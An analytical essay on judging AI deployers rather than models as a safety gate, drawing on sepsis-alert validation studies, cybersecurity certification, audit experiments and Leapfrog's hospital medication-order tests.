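# Judging the organization that deploys an AI system, rather than the model, as a safety gate

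## What it means to assess the deployer instead of the model

A safety gate is a decision point at which someone allows, limits or refuses a deployment on safety grounds. In the familiar gates for artificial intelligence (AI), testers measure how accurate a model is or what dangerous things it can do, and someone uses the results to decide whether to deploy it. Other gates assess the deployer, the organization that will use the system in its own operations or services. The developer is the organization that built the system, and a developer that runs its own model is also a deployer. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, assesses deployers when it certifies their use of AI, and an AI company does so when it vets customers before giving them access to its most capable models. Much of the evidence on whether such assessments predict safe use comes from hospitals and computer security,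 where people were scoring organizations long before AI was a concern.

### One sepsis alarm, two hospitals

Sepsis is organ failure caused by infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US vendor of electronic health records, supplies a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Suppose two hospitals use the same version.

The first hospital checks the model on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the Mass General Brigham health system trained the model on about 250,000 local patient visits, then ran it while keeping the scores hidden from clinicians. The first hospital also decides who will respond to the alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* recounts that the clinical team at Duke chose rapid-response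 nurses, because experience with an earlier system had suggested that frontline staff were too tired of alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency department where nurses receive the alert and judge whether to call the physician, which they did about 55% of the time. The second hospital switches the software on at a standard setting and leaves the alerts to whoever sees them.

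*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) shows what the second hospital misses. The study evaluated version 2 of Epic's model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland (0.5 is no better than chance). To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital like Michigan's that used Emory's setting would miss more cases than it had planned for, while one like Emory's that used Michigan's setting would overwhelm its staff with false alarms. Even at the right setting, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients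 had sepsis, so someone has to work out which alarms are false.

All four systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so these figures describe hospitals that take that step. The evidence for hospitals that skip it is only rough. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two county emergency departments at the threshold Epic recommended. The model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. This version was older and the patients were different, and the results don't show that the county hospitals were careless. But Epic's own defense of version 1 also suggests that tuning matters. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported an area under the curve of 63% there, against the 76% to 83% that Epic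 had reported. Epic replied, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the study left out the tuning a hospital must do before real use. If that is right, the product's accuracy depends partly on work at the hospital, and a regulator cannot determine whether that work was done by testing the product as shipped.

Wong and colleagues attribute much of the spread across the four systems to differences in patients, so it shouldn't be read as a ranking of the systems' competence. The model did worse at referral centers, where people are sicker and sepsis more often begins late in the stay. One of their explanations, though, does concern how a hospital runs. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process one. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases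 had met the criteria before the model had a usable score, compared with about 10% at Emory.

### The model, the use and the organization

A safety gate can cover the model, its intended use, and the organization that will run it. Assessing the model means examining its accuracy on reference cases, its errors for different groups, and the harmful tasks it can perform. Assessing the intended use means examining how the output will be used, such as whether a sepsis score only prompts a nurse to look again or automatically orders drugs, as well as who would be harmed by a mistake and whether anyone could reverse it. Assessing the organization means checking whether it has enough staff to answer alerts, has someone with authority to switch the system off, and regularly checks that the system still works.

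Rules that sort deployments by use can treat very different organizations alike. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) criticizes the European Union's AI Act for putting a multinational with in-house lawyers and audit protocols in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with an off-the-shelf tool and little capacity to oversee it. The criticism seems fair, if limited, but Terren's main example is weaker. A hiring system marked down applicants from women's colleges, and Terren blames the setting instead of the technology, yet testing the model on matched applications would have exposed the fault.

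*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes cases in which the organization was the obstacle. In a large public school system, one team built a tool that estimates children's body measurements from photographs, to identify those who may need a referral. Early development took about two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six more because each site needed approvals and coordination. A second tool, which listens to children read aloud, was still in a limited pilot while reviewers asked for referral routes and limits on who could see a child's risk score. Both projects stalled, but neither is a case of harm, so they are evidence that institutions affect whether a system gets launched, not whether it is safe afterwards.

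The boundaries also leak. Once a hospital has trained a vendor's model on its own patients, the model is partly the hospital's work.

### The instruments

**A maturity model** ranks an organization by how fully it has adopted a set of practices, usually in numbered levels. The US Department of Energy's *C2M2 Self Evaluation Guide* explains one for cybersecurity. Staff who know the systems meet for a day with a facilitator, who reads out each practice in ten areas. The group agrees on whether each practice is fully, largely, partially or not implemented. The answers must describe the organization's practices on the day of the workshop, so planned work doesn't count. For example, if the participants think their disaster recovery plan is too out of date to use, they must answer as if they had none.

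An organization reaches a level in an area only if it fully or largely implements every practice at that level and below. This rule can produce odd results in the area for managing the security program, which has 2 practices at level 1, 13 more at level 2 and 9 more at level 3. A company that only partially implements one of the level 1 practices but fully implements the other 23 practices is at level 0, while a company that largely implements the two level 1 practices and nothing else is at level 1. According to the guide, reaching the top level in every area may not suit every organization.

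**A readiness index** scores, before a deployment, whether an organization has the people, data, rules and resources for it. Legara and colleagues contrast this with maturity models, because a ministry or a hospital may be "AI ready" in general and still lack the trained operators or the legal basis that one system needs. Their framework covers operations, data, human oversight, money and law. One item is whether qualified reviewers are available and have clear authority to override the system. To check this, an assessor would want names, working hours and a written rule. The result is a stage, from not ready through limited pilot to broader deployment. The framework is strictly a readiness screen rather than an index, because Legara and colleagues decline to add the answers into one number. They say two cases cannot justify weights or cut-offs, and they present the framework as a guide to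 judgment that has not yet been validated.

**A certification audit** ends in a formal statement by an outside body that an organization meets a standard. Accreditation is a similar statement, often about a whole institution. The US Department of Defense runs a certification program for contractors that hold sensitive information. Despite its name, it is more a set of certificates than a maturity model. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the online text of the federal rule, lists 15 security requirements at level 1, 110 at level 2 and a further 24 at level 3. DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide* gives the assessor three methods: interview, examine and test. For example, a level 3 requirement in CustomsMobile's copy of the rule is that the contractor verify the integrity of critical software, using methods such as cryptographic signatures. The assessor can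 read the policy, ask the responsible engineer how it works, and ask to see it done. In *CMMC Level 2 Self Assessments*, the security company Redspin describes that last step as a live demonstration, such as a shared screen showing the configuration, and finds that online advice leaves it out most often.

**A competence audit** checks what staff know or can do. In a shallow audit, the assessor counts training certificates. In a deeper one, the assessor tests staff, for example by asking sepsis nurses whether a score of 60 means a patient has a 60% chance of sepsis. It doesn't, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model* points out, and a nurse who thinks it does will misjudge many patients. For a still deeper audit, the assessor can watch staff handle a series of simulated alerts, some of them false.

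**A site test** checks a system as one organization has installed and configured it, using cases where the right answer is known. For example, it might measure what share of the patients who developed sepsis at a hospital last month were flagged beforehand, at the threshold the hospital intends to use. One way to measure this is silent running, in which the system processes current patients' data but staff don't see its alerts. The "right answers" can be unreliable. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so they did not count patients whose sepsis was never treated. A site test of this kind covers only the installed software, so other instruments are needed to assess whether staff respond to the alerts.

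### Who gives the score, and what it counts

Most of these instruments come in two forms, one where the organization scores itself and one where an outsider verifies the score, and the results can differ greatly. *Validation of a measure of hospital maternal level of care* cites a finding by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that 46.4% of hospitals had a discrepancy in the level of maternity care they assigned themselves, and most of these had overestimated. The same study suggests that such errors are the likely reason why earlier research found no better results at hospitals claiming the highest level. Inaccurate self-scores can therefore make weak organizations look more capable than they are and hide a real link between capacity and outcomes.

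Verification costs money, and the Pentagon is reconsidering the expense. In July 2026 it suspended the November deadline for contractors to get outside certification at CMMC level 2. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, reports a university technology association's view that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. During the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), the department relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations. Its chief information officer wants less weight on assessments of a single point in time. More than half of commenters supported the pause, but they were contractors affected by the program, so their support is some evidence about burden and very little about security. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward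 for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

Scores also differ in whether they measure process, such as whether staff wrote the plan, answered the alert or gave the antibiotic within the hour, or outcomes, meaning what happened to the people the system was supposed to protect. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* includes a self-reported survey item that measures only process. Hospitals state what share of their predictive AI they have evaluated on their own data for accuracy and for bias, and what share they monitor after launch. A hospital could report that it had evaluated all of its models even if it found that every one performed poorly.

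Some studies measure both process and outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a single-center randomized trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning flag in the record, together with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics, a process measure, from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the first 28, an outcome measure, rose from 22.5 to 24.1. Because the comparison group received standard care, the trial cannot separate the software's effect from the pharmacist's.

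### What a score could be good for

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome. To measure it, a researcher scores many deployers, later counts the harm at each, and checks whether the high scorers had less. The invented figures below show how a score can pass that test and still mislead. Each cell gives the number of hospitals that had a serious incident in the year after the assessment.

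| | High readiness score | Low readiness score |
|---|---|---|
| Large hospitals | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Small hospitals | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All hospitals | 8 of 100 (8%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

Among hospitals of the same size, the score makes no difference to incidents, so a small hospital that worked its way up to a high score would be no safer. Low scorers have twice the incidents in the bottom row because large hospitals here are safer for other reasons and also find it easier to score well. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who chose or was able to join them, not from the effect of joining.

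Real data show a similar but less clear pattern. *Hospital Performance, the Local Economy, and the Local Workforce* found that US hospitals that reported a full set of seven heart-care measures in both 2004 and 2007 performed better than those with gaps in their reporting. They were also disproportionately large, more often had a teaching mission, and were in areas with stronger economies and workforces. The performance gap persisted among hospitals with similar local advantages, so location cannot explain all of it. Size might explain the rest, or good management might, since it could produce both complete reporting and better care.

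Incremental validity is how much a score improves a forecast that already uses other information. In the table, the readiness score adds nothing once the number of beds is known. For a safety gate, the most important other information is the model evaluation, and a deployer assessment could add what that evaluation lacks. Two hospitals that install the same software for the same purpose have the same model evaluation, which cannot be used to distinguish between them. If one goes on to harm more patients, the reason is its patients, setup, staff or luck. A deployer score is useful if it identifies that hospital in advance, and does so better than a site test or a quick look at the patient mix.

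Any such assessment raises three questions. Do deployers with better scores cause less harm? Are the scored practices the reason? Does the score add anything to testing the model? A regulator who only wants to sort deployers doesn't need a yes to the second question, because a score can predict harm even if the scored practices don't affect it, at least until organizations learn to raise the score directly. But if the regulator hopes to make deployers safer by having them earn better scores, the scored practices must actually reduce harm.

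## Why the deployer could matter, and what a useful gate must predict

### Reasons to look beyond the model

Engineers assessed products in their setting long before language models existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) traces safety engineering back to about 1950, when spaceflight and some military projects created new risks. It gives the example of a humanoid robot that needs different controls in a care home than in a factory. The same logic applies to the people in charge of a system. Suppose a model drafts 10,000 medication letters a year and makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of them. A clinic whose reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes sends out 10 dangerous letters, while one whose reviewers catch half sends out 50. To get the second clinic down to 10 without better reviewers, the developer would have to cut the model's error rate from 1% to 0.2%. Because the two rates multiply,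 reviewers matter less as the model improves. At one mistake in 10,000 letters, the clinics would differ by less than one dangerous letter a year.

When someone deliberately misuses a model, its output may contain no sign of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email whose malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, describes heavy traffic about flaws in an open-source code library, which might come from the library's maintainers, who want to fix them, or from a government agency that wants to exploit them. The outputs could be identical, and only someone who knew the customer could tell the difference.

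Deployers also change what they run. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to make a model more capable without retraining the base model. One is to use more computing on each answer, which let a small open model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another is to build tools around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor. Governments could also add material the developer never had, such as classified lists of software flaws. A developer can't try every such combination before release. Goemans and colleagues concede that the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so the model still limits what anyone can build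 on it. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a developer that might benefit if some responsibility moved to its customers, but the examples hold up.

The number of settings makes this worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that general-purpose models are used in so many ways that it is very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure, and that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict real-world behavior. It proposes examining real deployments, including how different users interact with the system and what happens as a result. That supports site tests and monitoring at least as much as it supports scoring organizations.

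Brundage argues more directly for assessing organizations, though mainly with developers in mind. One of his arguments also applies well to deployers. Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, and an inspector who examines only the system in front of them can't rule out that kind of deception. A deployer could likewise show an inspector one configuration and run another. His efficiency argument is a poor fit for deployers. He would rather inspectors assess companies because inspectors have limited time and a handful of AI companies each release many systems, but a single model may have thousands of deployers.

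### Objections and replies

An organization can score well on a readiness index and still intend harm. The index rewards trained staff, clear procedures and secure systems, and an intelligence agency planning a cyberattack may have all of these. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the fall of 2025. Such a group would probably outscore most hospitals on technical capacity. For this kind of applicant, a higher score means more risk, because its capacity makes it dangerous.

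Ordinary companies can have the same problem in a milder form. Terren's example is social media recommendation systems, which work as designed but, he argues, amplify polarization because the platforms profit from attention. A platform could have excellent engineers and complete records and still amplify polarization. Terren complains that the EU's AI Act includes no systematic examination of what deployers are trying to achieve.

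A gate can check an applicant's identity, ownership and purpose as well as its competence, but the assessor should keep the results separate, because good staff training can't make up for doubt about who the customer is. Applicants can lie about their purpose, but whoever hosts the model can keep monitoring them after admission. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is much easier than building safety into the model, since an analyst can judge an account by hundreds of queries instead of one. None of this helps with models whose weights anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor would also put most defenses against misuse at the attack's target, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, rather than rely mainly on vetting deployers. A competence check is therefore best understood as a gate against accidents and neglect.

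Another objection is that some failures come with the model, whoever runs it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also think it makes sense to study models when the concern is wrong answers, as in an investigation that found high error rates on election questions. Goemans and colleagues add the risk of monoculture, where so many organizations use the same few models that a subtle flaw turns up everywhere. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. This seems right, and it counts against replacing model evaluations with deployer assessments. Even a well-run deployer inherits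 the model's flaws, though it might notice them sooner and switch the system off.

The objection with the most evidence behind it is that organizations can produce the paperwork without doing what it describes. In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance services, of helping customers do this. The Tech (2026) reports that the writer was a former client and that Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve fabricated evidence for two widely used security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. DeepDelver, in *Delve*, describes pre-filled forms on which the client only had to click "save". Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive called the allegations "falsified".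 If they are true, many companies hold certificates that are almost no evidence of their security. IANS notes that companies that relied on the certificates may bear the legal risk.

Firmer evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The rules already required auditors to requalify every two years and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that moved a randomly chosen half of 473 plants to a new system. The experimenters assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. A separate agency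 made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false passes by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The new system changed several things together, so the trial can't show which change mattered most.

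This is a good reason to think audits need not be a formality. It is less reassuring about audits of AI deployers, because a hospital's claim that its nurses feel free to override an alert is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, which a second agency can retake at the same spot within a couple of weeks.

### What a useful gate needs

Even honest assessments may not be worth using as a gate. For that, several things have to be true:

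1. Deployers differ widely in how much harm they would cause with the same model and use. If they are all about equally risky, it hardly matters which ones the gate refuses.
2. An assessor can measure the difference before deployment. Some weaknesses appear only later, such as nurses who stop answering alerts after months of false alarms.
3. The difference lasts as long as the permission does.
4. The score still predicts harm once organizations need it for access.
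5. The score adds to model tests and to cheap information such as past incidents.

Research on industrial safety raises doubts about whether such differences last. Many companies survey workers about safety climate, roughly how seriously the workers think their employer takes safety. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, by Bergman, Payne and colleagues, examined how long such surveys predict later incidents. It used four years of data from 42 chemical manufacturing sites, according to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*. The surveys predicted incidents best within the first month, and less well in the second and third. From four months out, the lead researcher said, they had "basically no predictive power". Workers' opinions may change faster than staffing or equipment, so a readiness index might stay predictive for longer,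 but a regulator who grants permission for a year should want evidence that it does.

Brundage is more optimistic about stability, arguing that organizations make better targets for oversight than AI systems because their policies and culture change more slowly. By his count, none of the leading AI companies had publicly updated its main safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more than four systems in the same period. This shows that the documents are stable, but not that staff follow them consistently from month to month.

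*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled earlier studies and found that injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than safety climate predicted injuries. Workers may lose faith in their employer after an accident, so that a poor score on a safety climate survey partly reflects past harm. If so, a regulator who already has the accident record would learn less from the survey than the raw correlation suggests. A new AI deployment may have no such record, so a score might be more useful there.

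### Counting false passes and false refusals

The following figures are invented. A regulator receives 1,000 applications to deploy a system, and 50 of the applicants (5%) would cause a serious incident within a year. The regulator could use either of two assessments. The stronger one catches 70% of the dangerous applicants and passes 80% of the safe ones, while the weaker one catches 40% and passes 70%.

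| | Stronger assessment | Weaker assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous applicants refused | 70% of 50 = 35 | 40% of 50 = 20 |
| Safe applicants refused | 20% of 950 = 190 | 30% of 950 = 285 |
| All applicants refused | 35 + 190 = 225 | 20 + 285 = 305 |
| Applicants admitted | 1,000 − 225 = 775 | 1,000 − 305 = 695 |
| Dangerous applicants admitted | 50 − 35 = 15 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Incident rate among those admitted | 15 ÷ 775 = 1.9% | 30 ÷ 695 = 4.3% |

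The stronger assessment cuts the incident rate by more than half. The weaker one refuses more applicants but achieves little. Refusing 305 applicants by lottery would exclude about 15 dangerous ones, and the weaker assessment catches only about five more than that. The weaker assessment does reduce total incidents from 50 to 30, which a regulator could present as a success, but most of that reduction comes from admitting fewer deployers. The lottery would have reduced the total to about 35.

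Even the stronger assessment wrongly refuses about 5.4 safe applicants for each dangerous one it stops. It's worth having only if a serious incident does more than 5.4 times as much harm as turning away a safe deployer. For the weaker assessment, the figure is about 14. Wrong refusals can also lead to deaths, for example if a hospital that would have used a sepsis alarm well doesn't get one. They probably won't affect all applicants equally either. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing may favor established companies, which can more easily afford the staff and the paperwork.

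Now suppose incidents are ten times rarer, with 50 dangerous applicants among 10,000. With the stronger assessment, the regulator still catches 35 of them but also refuses 20% of the 9,950 safe applicants, or 1,990. It admits 7,975, of whom 15 are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 0.5% of applicants to 0.19% of those admitted. The proportional improvement is about the same as before, but the regulator now refuses about 57 safe applicants for each dangerous one. With the weaker assessment, it refuses 2,985 safe applicants to catch 20 dangerous ones, or about 149 for each, and the dangerous share falls only to 0.43%. Such a gate therefore makes more sense where incidents are fairly common or extremely harmful.

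When incidents are rare, it's also hard to tell whether the regulator has the stronger or the weaker assessment. Suppose it admits 1,000 applicants regardless of score, as a trial, and 5 of them have serious incidents. On average, the stronger assessment would have flagged 3.5 of those 5 and the weaker one 2. But by chance, the weaker one would flag 3 or more about 32% of the time, and the stronger one would flag 2 or fewer about 16% of the time. Once the gate is in force, the regulator gets even less evidence, because refused applicants never deploy and nobody learns which of them would have been safe.

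A competence test cannot catch applicants who are both skilled and malicious. If 15 of the 50 dangerous applicants were both, even a perfect test would catch only the other 35.

A regulator can reduce the harm from false refusals by using intermediate stages between approval and refusal. Legara and colleagues suggest that some shortcomings should block a deployment, others should restrict it to a pilot, and others should only require monitoring. For instance, unsettled law on sharing the data might block a deployment, while a shortage of trained operators might still allow a small pilot with tighter safeguards. Pilots also produce some evidence about applicants whom the regulator would otherwise refuse.

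### When a score becomes a condition of access

Goodhart's law is often summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen without anyone lying. When nobody requires a plan for AI incidents, the organizations that write one are mostly those that worry about incidents and intend to use it, so having a plan is a sign of care. Once a regulator requires a plan, careless organizations write one too, and having one becomes a much weaker sign of care.

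The requirement can also make practice worse. Auditors can most easily check what leaves a record, and staff have limited hours. A hospital might move a nurse from reviewing alerts to documenting the review process, which would raise its score.

In the invented example, 225 applicants fail the stronger assessment. If 60% of them, dangerous and safe alike, buy template documents, change nothing else and pass at the second attempt, only 14 dangerous and 76 safe applicants remain refused. The regulator has then admitted 910 applicants, of whom 36 are dangerous, and the incident rate rises from 1.9% to 4.0%. If the same 60% instead fix their problems, the 21 dangerous applicants among them become safe. The regulator again admits 910, but only 15 are dangerous and the incident rate is 1.6%. The pass rate is 91% in both cases, so a regulator can't tell from a rising pass rate whether deployment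 is becoming safer.

Much of the false reporting in the Gujarat data consisted of readings just below the legal limit, presumably because those attract less attention than readings far below it. A regulator of AI deployers could similarly check whether a suspicious number of organizations only just reach the required level. Some of this clustering would be innocent, since few organizations will pay to do more than the rules require. To distinguish innocent results from false reports, the regulator would need to recheck a random sample without warning and compare the results with what the auditor reported. For instance, it could send fake alerts through the live system and count how many the staff catch.

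## Tests of the same decision-support software at different hospitals

Many US hospitals already run a test of this kind, though it checks their software instead of their staff. Their clinicians order drugs through computerized order entry, a program that can also warn them that an order is dangerous. These warnings are a form of clinical decision support, software that warns or advises clinicians about a particular patient. To test the warnings, hospital staff enter a ready-made set of invented patients, order drugs that would harm them and record what the software does. Hundreds of hospitals use the same products, so comparing their scores shows how much one product's performance varies between deployers.

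### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, which rates US hospitals for employers and other buyers of health care, introduced the test in 2008. Nearly 3,000 hospitals now take part, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?* The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The hospital downloads 9 to 13 invented patients, each with an age, weight, allergies, diagnoses and lab results. Staff have three hours to enter them into the live system or an exact copy of it.
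2. The hospital downloads the test orders. A clinician who regularly orders drugs there enters and signs each one, writes down any warning, and cancels the order. Pharmacists, nurses and IT staff may not do this step. If the hospital shows some clinicians fewer warnings than others, it must test the lowest setting.
3. Staff copy the results into an online form, a person chosen by the chief executive affirms that they are accurate, and the score appears immediately. The second and third steps together must also take no more than three hours.

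A hospital that exceeds either limit gets no score and must wait 120 days to try again, but most finish the whole test in under three hours. Hospital groups can't submit one test for all their sites, even if every site uses the same system, because Leapfrog expects the sites to set it up and use it differently.

The dangerous orders include ten times the proper dose of digoxin, a heart drug, and, for a patient with asthma, a type of beta-blocker that can trigger it. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all the scenarios came from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The software can pass by giving a warning or blocking the order. The score is the percentage of orders it handles correctly, excluding orders for drugs that clinicians can't order at that hospital. The Leapfrog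 Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) requires a score of 60% on at least 20 orders for the top rating.

Because staff report their own results, a hospital could cheat by claiming that every order drew a warning. Leapfrog therefore mixes in harmless control orders that should draw none, and gives no score to a hospital that reports warnings on too many of them. According to Classen and colleagues, the control orders and the time limit disqualify fewer than 1% of hospitals a year. This is only modestly reassuring, because the controls catch only crude cheating. A clinician who recognizes a tenfold overdose as dangerous could invent a warning for that order and not for the harmless ones. To make cheating harder, Leapfrog also varies the orders from hospital to hospital and, of the dangerous orders a hospital missed, identifies only those that could have been fatal. Holmgren and Bates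 (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, add that Leapfrog audits hospitals for accuracy.

Some other orders test for too many warnings, using drug pairs whose interaction is too minor to interrupt a doctor for. The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) explains that excessive warnings contribute to alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention. A warning on one of these pairs now counts as a wrong answer, but in 2017 it had no effect on the overall score.

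### One product at 358 hospitals

Most hospitals buy the rules behind their drug warnings from a specialist company and install them in a record system from another vendor. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested one such set of rules, Wolters Kluwer's Medi-Span, outside any record system. They kept it at factory settings with every warning switched on, and used a version of the test that one hospital had taken in 2018. Medi-Span scored 94%. The hospitals that used it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%.

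| Type of dangerous order | Product alone | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicates another drug | 100% | 75.0% |
| Interacts with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Patient is allergic | 100% | 96.6% |
| Given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
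| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |

In every row except the last, hospitals ranged from catching none of the dangerous orders to catching all of them. A regulator who knew only the product's 94% figure would have made the same forecast for every hospital.

Hospitals can change Medi-Span in many ways. They can hide interaction warnings below a chosen severity, or decide how far above the recommended dose an order must be to trigger a warning. Warnings can also fail because of the hospital's data. The software can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, for instance, but many hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in their records, so the warning doesn't appear.

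Local changes can also make the product safer. Hospitals did much better than Medi-Span alone on drugs ordered by the wrong route, partly because Medi-Span's editors had left out some unlikely cases. Many hospitals also make dangerous routes impossible to order. Some let clinicians order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, because injecting it into the spinal fluid can kill.

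The 94% isn't a sensible target for hospitals, since the product's score included no penalty for excessive warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital's doctors place 100 dangerous orders. The software warns about 66 of them, and the doctors heed 90% of the warnings, so 59 orders are stopped. The hospital then turns on every type of warning. The software now warns about 94 of the orders, but the doctors see so many trivial warnings that they heed only 60%, so 56 are stopped. The hospital's score has risen by 28 points, but three fewer dangerous orders are stopped. Some of the gap between 94% and 65.7% may therefore reflect good judgment. A hospital with many elderly patients, for example, might reasonably switch off most warnings about age. Co and colleagues still think hospitals need to turn on more types of warning, and they want vendors to make the warnings more specific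 so that clinicians can tolerate them.

Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which benefits if hospitals get the blame for missed warnings, and the company helped run the test of its own product. That is a reason for caution about the 94%, which comes from a single test. The hospital scores are harder for the company to influence, because they come from tests the hospitals took for Leapfrog between 2017 and 2019. But those scores are old, and the study left out orders that conflict with lab results and orders that call for monitoring, because the company couldn't test them.

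Co and colleagues also examined whether a hospital's characteristics predicted its score. All 358 hospitals in their study used Medi-Span, in record systems from four vendors. The record-system vendor explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. A model that included the vendor, the year, and the hospital's size, ownership, location, teaching status and membership of a larger group explained only 3.7%. Without the year, it would probably have explained less, because average scores rose from 61.1% to 68.8% over the three years. A regulator who guessed that every hospital had the average score would typically be off by about 15 points. Knowing everything in the model would reduce that error to about 14.7 points.

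The vendor's share is tiny partly because about 77% of the hospitals used the same record system, so differences between vendors had little chance to show up.

### Ten years of scores

Classen and colleagues found that vendors mattered more in a larger and more varied group of 2,314 hospitals, which took the test at least once between 2009 and 2018 and used record systems from 30 vendors. The mean score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%. By 2018, hospitals averaged 85.6% on simpler checks, such as those for allergies and drug interactions, but only 46.1% on checks that mostly depend on details such as the patient's diagnosis or lab results. Hospitals volunteered for the test, and they suspect that the volunteers cared more than most about safety, in which case the national average would have been lower.

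The vendor explained 9.9% of the variation in this group, and the vendor and hospital characteristics together explained 14.6%. Even so, hospitals using the best-scoring vendor averaged 67.4%, while those using the worst-scoring vendor averaged 53.4%. Some of that gap may reflect which hospitals could afford which system, but a buyer would be unwise to ignore it. However, at least one hospital achieved a perfect score with each of the leading vendors, so a hospital's choice of record system didn't guarantee a poor result.

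Some of the unexplained variation comes from luck rather than from how hospitals set up their software, because each hospital is tested on only a sample of the possible orders. In the first tests, each adult hospital received 50 orders (Leapfrog Group, 2010). If a hospital's software would catch 65% of all possible orders, its score on a random 50 would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Luck on that scale would account for roughly a fifth of the variation among the Medi-Span hospitals, leaving most of it unexplained.

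Co and colleagues describe some preliminary results from 2024. In one group, 17 hospitals that shared a record system and drug rules scored from 69% to 93%. With 50 orders each, luck alone could produce a spread of around 20 points among 17 identical hospitals, so these may differ very little. In another group, 16 hospitals that also shared a record system and drug rules scored from 26% to 89%, a range far too wide to be luck. A regulator who assessed that group's headquarters and then approved all its hospitals would have approved some with good drug warnings and some with very poor ones.

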